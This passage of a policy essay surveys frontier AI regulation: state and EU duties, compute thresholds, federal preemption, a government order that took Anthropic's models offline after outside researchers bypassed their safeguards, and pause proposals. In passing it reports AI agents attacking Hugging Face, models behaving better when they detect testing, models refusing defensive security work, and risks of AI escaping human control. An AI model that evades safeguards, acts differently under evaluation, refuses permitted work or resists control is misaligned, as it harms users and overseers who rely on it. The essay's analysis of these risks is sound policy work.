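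The main advance in Illinois is that, from 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must receive all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. Google proposed to show auditors far less. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees the audit requirement as a move from asking companies to document their precautions to asking them to demonstrate that those precautions work as intended.

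The audit still checks whether a company follows the framework it wrote, so a developer with weak rules can pass. But it would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an outsider would have had to judge what the framework required. According to Latham & Watkins, most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no other American AI law requires outside audits, though Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

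CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, examines which state bills became law. Its main finding is that the strictest bills failed and the ones closest to existing industry practice passed. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt, which would have required annual audits and a way to shut a model down, and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois bill passed. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending.

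The successful bills also lost provisions before they passed. New York's lawmakers removed a ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk, and both New York and California removed a requirement for outside evaluation. CSIS suggests that after SB 53 passed in its milder form, it became a benchmark that the other bills moved towards.

This pattern helps explain why the laws changed company behaviour so little. A bill that mainly requires what leading developers already do meets less opposition but adds less protection. The Illinois audit is a partial exception. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while trade groups criticised the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test that, but SB 1047's failure delayed compulsory audits in the United States by about two years.

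### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties apply to a model if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, or if the European Commission designates it. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

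The Act leaves the details to a code of practice that companies may sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses still has to meet its legal duties and show in some other way that it does.

According to CSIS, the code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. It also has more reporting deadlines than the American laws. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, although the Act mainly covers models on the European market and one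 of the models involved was unreleased.

The most important difference from SB 53 is that a developer can faithfully follow its own safety framework and still break EU law if the framework is weak. The EU requires the developer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can decide that it has not done enough. Under SB 53, following even a weak framework satisfies the developer's duty to comply with it.

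The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million. In the running example, a fine of that size would deter a developer from saving $80 million if it thought its chance of being fined was above about 27% (80 ÷ 300).

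Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with the timetable for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, and would have left these four duties in place.

### Why a compute threshold can miss capable models

A compute threshold is a rough stand-in for a model's capability, which is what lawmakers care about. Capability also depends on how efficiently the developer uses its computing power, and that efficiency improves quickly.

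Suppose efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to produce now would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. By then, another developer could build an equally capable model that SB 53 would not cover. A few weeks later, such a model could also fall below the EU's lower threshold.

Developers can also make small models more capable by training them on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Most of the computation then goes into the larger model. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed that provision. CSIS points out that a rule naming one technique could miss later ones.

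In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, using estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. The three were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and newer models had already overtaken all of them. If Anthropic's Claude models fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, as this count suggests, the law does not compel Anthropic to publish risk summaries for them, although the company publishes such assessments anyway.

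A threshold can also cover too much. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 feared a fixed number would eventually cover routine AI development while missing efficient smaller models. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26 operations without being near the frontier.

Lawmakers use compute thresholds because the alternatives have their own problems. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law applies, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), the experts who advised California thought that training compute might be the "most attractive option". They warned against thresholds based on features of the company, such as its number of employees, because these could miss important developers. SB 53's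 revenue test has that weakness, since a laboratory with billions in investment and no product to sell would escape most of the law's duties.

The EU combines a numerical threshold with judgement, so the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose ways to deal with smaller developers that posed a substantial danger. The final version only requires the state's technology department to recommend better definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them. Designation is faster and harder to evade, but companies may not know whether they will be next.

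### Whether federal law should override the states

Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* argues that differing state safety standards, reporting requirements and agencies would raise costs and discourage investment. It also objects that California could end up setting policy for the whole country.

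The cost argument is more convincing for AI law in general than for frontier safety law. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, but only three states have comprehensive frontier safety laws, and those laws share most of their text. A company that has written a framework for California can use nearly all of it in New York and Illinois. The objection about California's influence is harder to dismiss. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), and a developer is unlikely to build a less careful model for the other 47 states.

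Opponents of preemption fear that Congress would replace state laws with something weaker. If Congress gave companies 30 days to report an incident, California could keep its stricter 15-day deadline only if the federal rule were a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, rather than a ceiling. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) records that in December 2025 Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing an attempt by the federal communications regulator to override state AI laws.

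In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes the company's proposal for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states agree on safeguards while the federal government works towards a national standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". In a less ordinary final step, Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

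Basing a national law on existing state rules could be faster than starting from nothing, and the rules would at least have been tried. But OpenAI helped shape the rules it wants to make national. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that the company successfully influenced the transparency laws in California and New York. If Congress adopted these rules and barred states from adding to them, the gap that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported could become national, and no state could close it. However, OpenAI has asked California to close part of that gap. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), it also called for mandatory national requirements and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts.

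Congress has not yet overridden state AI laws. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 remains in force.

Two federal proposals would build on the states' approach. In September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors and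 would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years.

Three years is much shorter than the moratorium Congress dropped, and the audits would be stronger than anything now in force in California or New York. But three years is still a long time in a field where SB 53 needed amending within seven months of taking effect. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, and it could conflict with some of the testing and control requirements California lawmakers had just proposed.

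## Government testing before release and the power to block a model

Under California's law, a developer can write a weak safety plan, follow it exactly and release its model. A government with blocking power could stop the release. No American statute specifies when or how officials may block an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department did something similar by letter, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide within hours.

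### From notice to appeal

A complete system of testing before release has six steps:

1. Notice: the developer tells an agency that it plans to release a model the rule covers.
2. Access: the agency gets the model, preferably both with and without its safeguards.
3. Tests: agency staff measure what the model can do and how easily they can get around the safeguards.
4. Finding: they write down what they learned and how sure they are.
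5. Decision: an official allows the release, attaches conditions or stops it.
6. Appeal: the company can contest the decision before someone who did not make it.

Access to a version without safeguards matters because testers who see only the finished product can't tell whether a model lacks a skill or has one that its safeguards block. A blocked skill would become usable if someone later removed the safeguards.

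The law also has to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If companies may then release their models, an understaffed agency will let almost everything through, but if they have to keep waiting, it could hold up the whole industry without ever finding a dangerous model.

### What the American and British testers can do

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests frontier models, but only with developers' consent. The American body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the department's standards institute access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the results.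 CAISI can look for weaknesses and tell a company about them, but it can't demand access to a model, order a fix or delay a release.

Outsiders now learn less from CAISI's work. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) noted that it was still tiny and had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That would give political staff direct contact with the people who write the findings.

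The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either, but it publishes more. It reported, for example, that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being tested, a problem other evaluators could also face. Companies also use its expertise before releasing models. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, the institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

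The European Commission, by contrast, can order a model off the European market, although developers do not need its approval before they release one.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version with no new mandatory regulations.

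Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary review. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

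The test covers only hacking, so the review would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could also miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find them. It notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, which might teach attackers something, but companies and their customers need to know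 the procedure.

The order also gives companies no legal protection in return for cooperating (a "safe harbour"), as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted against a company that had already let officials test its safeguards.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

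At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

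The department often sends such private letters about chip exports to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

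Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had tried to control model weights before, but never a model itself. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying code or technology. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought it lacked that authority. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

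On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about serious ways around those safeguards.

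It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the order, because Anthropic published a detailed account and the government did not. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists rated highly the safeguards that another part of their department had treated as a national security threat. Officials may have had other evidence that they could not share.

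### What improvising costs

The main advantage of improvised action is speed. Three days after the release, the department acted on a weakness that thousands of hours of testing had apparently missed. Tests required by law before release might have missed it too, so any standing rule would also need an emergency power for dangers discovered after release.

But the order was far broader than the problem, at least as Anthropic described it. Users around the world lost a product because of one narrow technique. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every such technique, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. The government did not publish a standard, so other companies had to guess what would lead to another letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, as DW reported.

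Five Democratic senators described the wider harms in a letter of 4 August, published in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Hospitals, banks and allied governments have less reason to build on an American model if it can become unavailable overnight, and may choose a Chinese one instead. The senators noted that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order, though share prices move for many reasons. Their other example is stronger. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help with much of the work. Developers who fear another order have a reason to make their models refuse even more, which would hurt defenders as well as attackers.

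Improvised action can also discourage openness. Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and lost access to its own product anyway. A less cooperative company might decide it is safer to show the government nothing. Anyone who finds a flaw in a competitor's model also now knows that a call to senior officials can get the model taken off the market. Amazon had little to gain from this because it sells access to Anthropic's models, but a direct rival would benefit.

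A standing rule takes years to pass and can lock in the wrong test. But it settles, before an emergency, the questions the senators had to ask afterwards: who decides, by what criteria, how a company can present its own evidence, how long a decision takes, and how officials distinguish an isolated bypass from an unacceptable danger. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block models, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

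### The bills in Congress

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposes an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. He asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. Because the Senate never voted, nobody knows how much support the bill had. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner will keep trying.

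A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced AI to give the department information about their systems, as ARI explains. Developers could not deploy a system without complying, and the energy secretary would report to Congress every year and recommend further oversight, according to CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*. As these accounts describe it, the ban would apply to a developer that refused to take part, not to a model that did badly in the tests. In September the two senators pressed for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

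The draft with the clearest blocking power comes from Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about it. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how far this power should go or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that government experts take part.

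| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | A new AI Safety Board | Examine a model for 45 days | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department | Bar deployment by developers that don't comply | Still waiting for a vote |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Not agreed | Block certain unsafe models, subject to a court challenge | Not introduced |

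*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 11 September the negotiators disagreed over how far the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill should go. By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a separate bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

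Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cruz will lose his chair, which would normally pass to Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. She wants strong federal standards and independent testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

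A stricter bill therefore has a better chance of leaving committee than it did in September, but becoming law will be harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican support. They will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies.

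### Two kinds of mistake

Any test will sometimes clear a dangerous model or stop a safe one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers want to release 40 frontier models a year and 2 of them are dangerous. The government's test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, each year would look like this:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
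| Held back | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Released | 0.4 | 34.2 |
| Total | 2 | 38 |

Dangerous models are rare, so even with a fairly good test, only about 30% of the models the government held back would be dangerous (1.6 out of 5.4). This would make the system hard to defend in public, because companies could point to several needless delays every year, while nobody would see the disasters that the test prevented.

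Whether the test is worth having depends on the cost of each mistake. Let H be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Leaving aside the cost of the testing itself, the system does more good than harm if

1.6H > 3.8D

Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, so that H is $2 billion. If each false alarm costs the developer and its customers $500 million, the system prevents $3.2 billion of expected harm a year at a cost of $1.9 billion. But if officials take twice as long to resolve each false alarm and its cost doubles, the annual cost rises to $3.8 billion, which is more than the harm prevented. A fast second review could therefore matter as much as a more accurate test.

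The government could also make the test stricter. If it then caught 95% of dangerous models but flagged 30% of safe ones, it would stop another 0.3 dangerous models a year and cause 7.6 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 25 times as harmful as delaying a safe one. This is probably not true of a model that makes ordinary fraud a little easier, but it could easily be true of one that could help start a pandemic or escape human control. A company can still sell its model after a delay, but nobody can undo mass deaths, so the standard should be stricter for irreversible dangers than for harm that people can repair.

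Officials can also detect one of the two mistakes more easily than the other. If they block a safe model, the company will complain at once and bring evidence, but they learn that they have cleared a dangerous one only when something goes wrong. If models behave better because they recognise a test, the share of dangerous models that testing catches could fall from 80% to 40% without anything unusual appearing in the agency's records.

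### Capture, expertise and political misuse

The objection David Sacks makes most forcefully is regulatory capture, and fixed costs are part of that objection. If preparing a model for government review costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. The cartel charge that Cohere's Aidan Gomez made against the largest labs could apply equally to a government test they helped write.

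The Senate draft would avoid most of the cost problem because it would apply only to the most advanced models. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. The government could also pay for the tests. But limiting the rule to a few companies would not reduce the risk that one of them captures the agency. Anthropic has offered the government staff to work alongside its testers, computing power, and evaluations that officials could apply across the industry. This help is valuable to a small agency, and the offer may be sincere, but a competitor could end up having to pass a test that Anthropic designed. The agency would need to take tests from several sources and let people outside the industry check them.

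CAISI's condition in November supports the objection that the state lacks expertise, because a tiny office without a permanent leader can't examine 40 models a year in any depth. But Britain built a respected testing institute in about three years, so the weakness is at least partly a choice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that private organisations could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. They can pay the salaries specialists expect. However, the officials who decide whether to block a model would still have to understand the results, which the FAA failed to do with the Boeing 737 MAX.

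The NSA already has experts on hacking, but it works in secret. Representative Lori Trahan prefers the Commerce Department for her own bill because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it". Congress may have to choose between the agency with the most expertise and the one that outsiders can most easily check.

Political misuse is a more serious worry, because a government that can take a company's main product off the market can punish it for almost anything. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the June order was another attempt to target the company. No public evidence proves this, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation for ending the controls did not dispel the suspicion. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that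 Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The word could refer to resistance to hackers or to answers that the administration likes.

Amodei would let the government block a model only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wants safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he leaves their design open. Written findings from testers outside the White House would help prevent such abuses, because a court could compare them with an official's decision.

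The best reply to the objection is that officials issued the June order without a dedicated law. They used a statute written for other purposes, gave no public reasons and let the company argue its case only after its models were offline. A narrow law would be an improvement only if it also limited the older powers. If Congress created a careful procedure but left export controls as they are, an impatient official could skip the procedure and send another letter. Courts may also be too slow to help. Few lawsuits finish in 18 days, and a company losing sales may accept the government's terms before a judge rules.

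### Aircraft, medicines and delay

Meta and other companies object to delay, with some reason, since 45 days is a large part of a new model's most profitable months. A company can reduce the loss by giving the agency access while it finishes its own checks. But any remaining delay also hurts customers, including security teams that would use a better model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The June order gives trusted partners early access, which helps some of these customers.

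According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, by which time a frontier model would be long obsolete. Most of that time is spent on human trials, though. Once a company has submitted its results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish most reviews of new drugs in ten months, or six for urgent ones. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of this work, and the FDA commits to deadlines in return. AI developers could also pay for quick reviews, although an agency that depends on their fees would have a reason to please them.

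Amodei prefers the comparison with aviation. The FAA certifies an aircraft design once, before airlines carry passengers in it, and can ground every copy if a fault appears later. That approach suits AI models, which also exist in many identical copies. But AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure, and they lack the agreed methods and decades of accident records that aviation engineers have. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also perform better because it has detected that it is being tested. And no agency can withdraw downloaded copies of an open-weight model from use the way the FAA can ground aircraft.

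The FAA and the FDA also regulate products before they go on sale. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype. A drug company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and can begin the test after 30 days unless the agency objects. The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, would let the government block only a model's release, so a company could still use an unreleased model internally.

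## What a general pause would stop, and the arguments for and against it

A general pause would stop the training of models, whereas the Senate draft covers only their release. Anyone who orders a pause has to say which training it forbids, who must stop and for how long, who checks compliance, and what conditions allow training to resume.

A pause would even have to define "training." Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, which has traditionally taken most of the computation, and then improve it by trial and reward. They also run many small experiments to find more efficient methods, and they can get better answers from an existing model by letting it reason for longer. A pause that covered only large training runs would let much of this work continue, so AI would keep improving, though more slowly.

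### From an open letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the AI Safety Index, made the best-known call for a pause. In an open letter, it asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs were to use that time to agree on shared safety rules. The institute said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly, according to the passage quoted in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

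The letter did not explain how to measure a model's power before training it, or who would check. It had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) described the statement as a call for a pause until superintelligence is proven safe and controllable. More than 1,000 people signed at first, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Decoder reported that Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said the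 proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

Under the 2025 statement, companies could keep building stronger models as long as these fell short of superintelligence. That avoids much of the harm a general pause would do, but nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. Scientific consensus could also take a very long time to reach, given how much the researchers in the *Svenska Dagbladet* survey disagreed.

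A much more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed adequate precautions. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while people kept access to current, safe uses of AI.

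The proposed treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and would require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would register and monitor any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The cluster limit follows from how long training would take on a small cluster. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 5.5 × 10^20 a day. An unregistered cluster at the limit would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone could still cheat by linking several small clusters, but they would have to hide all of them.

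The Team Human campaign brought these ideas to a much larger audience in autumn 2026. According to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, its supporters include online creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined, among them Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, and the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signatories call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's plan goes further and endorses the 2025 statement. It also proposes that governments track AI chips and set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

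| | What must stop | Who must stop | For how long | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | All AI labs | At least six months | Nobody named | The end of the period |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | No fixed time | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and dangerous research | Countries in a coalition led by the US and China | Possibly decades | The coalition, by tracking chips and their use | Development can proceed without the main risks |
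| Team Human | Progress faster than an agreed limit, and smarter-than-human AI | The US, China and other major nations | No fixed time | A watchdog like the IAEA | For smarter-than-human AI, scientific agreement and public consent |

More people sign a short statement partly because it leaves hard questions unanswered. One creator signed Team Human's statement to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation, and neither reason commits them to supporting a treaty that could last for decades.

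### The case for stopping

Nobody can yet show that a much more capable system would stay under human control. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models in July 2026 rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, so it weakens as models become more capable. Cotra complains that the field has nothing like an engineer's calculation for a bridge, and this applies even more to models that do not exist yet. Supporters of a pause conclude that developers should have to make the safety case before training such a model.

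They also point out that some mistakes are permanent. The trade-off can be put in rough numbers. Suppose people would enjoy the benefits of advanced AI for N years, a pause delays those benefits by T years, and it lowers the chance of losing everything by r. The pause is then worthwhile if, roughly,

rN > T

If N is 100, a five-year pause has to lower the risk by more than 5 percentage points, and a six-month pause by more than half a point. The formula leaves out deaths in the catastrophe, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also treats benefits to people alive today and to later generations as interchangeable, although someone who dies during the pause gains nothing from a later cure.

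Most of the disagreement is about how much each year of delay would lower the risk. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning supports a temporary halt as well as the slower development he prefers. But if researchers eventually need stronger models to learn anything new, the tenth year of a pause would lower the risk much less than the first.

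The third argument for a pause is that it would keep the technology from changing while lawmakers wrote the rules. SB 53 needed amending within seven months of taking effect, and the Senate's talks on blocking unsafe models stalled while companies released several new models. A pause would also give the industry a reason to help lawmakers finish, although companies waiting to resume training might accept any rules, including weak ones.

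Häggström argues that slowing down is not enough. After Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, he wrote that this would slow the car in his fog comparison only to 85 km/h, not to 50. If six more generations of Anthropic's models remain before the company can no longer stop its AI from taking control, the waits would give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 more days. He calls six generations optimistic because it assumes that dangerous AI is still that far off.

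The calculation shows how little a short wait achieves if nothing else changes. It leaves out what researchers might discover in those 84 days and assumes that Anthropic would ignore any warning it found. It also covers only the promise Anthropic made on its own. Under the same assumptions, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for every company would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström's moral case for stopping unilaterally does not depend on the result of this calculation.

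### Lost benefits, rivals and a sudden jump

One argument against a pause is that it could delay cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a short delay would mean that many people die of diseases AI would otherwise have cured in time.

Supporters can answer that a pause need not take away the models people already use. Researchers could keep using them to search for drugs, and human trials would still take most of the time before a drug reached patients. Slower progress might also be very fast. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026, describe a slowdown agreed between the United States and China under which economic growth would still roughly double every year. That answer works better for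 a slowdown than for a halt, and better for a two-year halt than for a thirty-year one. Some people would still die of diseases that a stronger model could have helped to cure.

Another objection is that a pause gives an advantage to anyone who keeps developing AI. Amodei warns that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. This is a strong objection to a pause in one country, but it does not apply to a general pause that works, because rivals would have stopped too.

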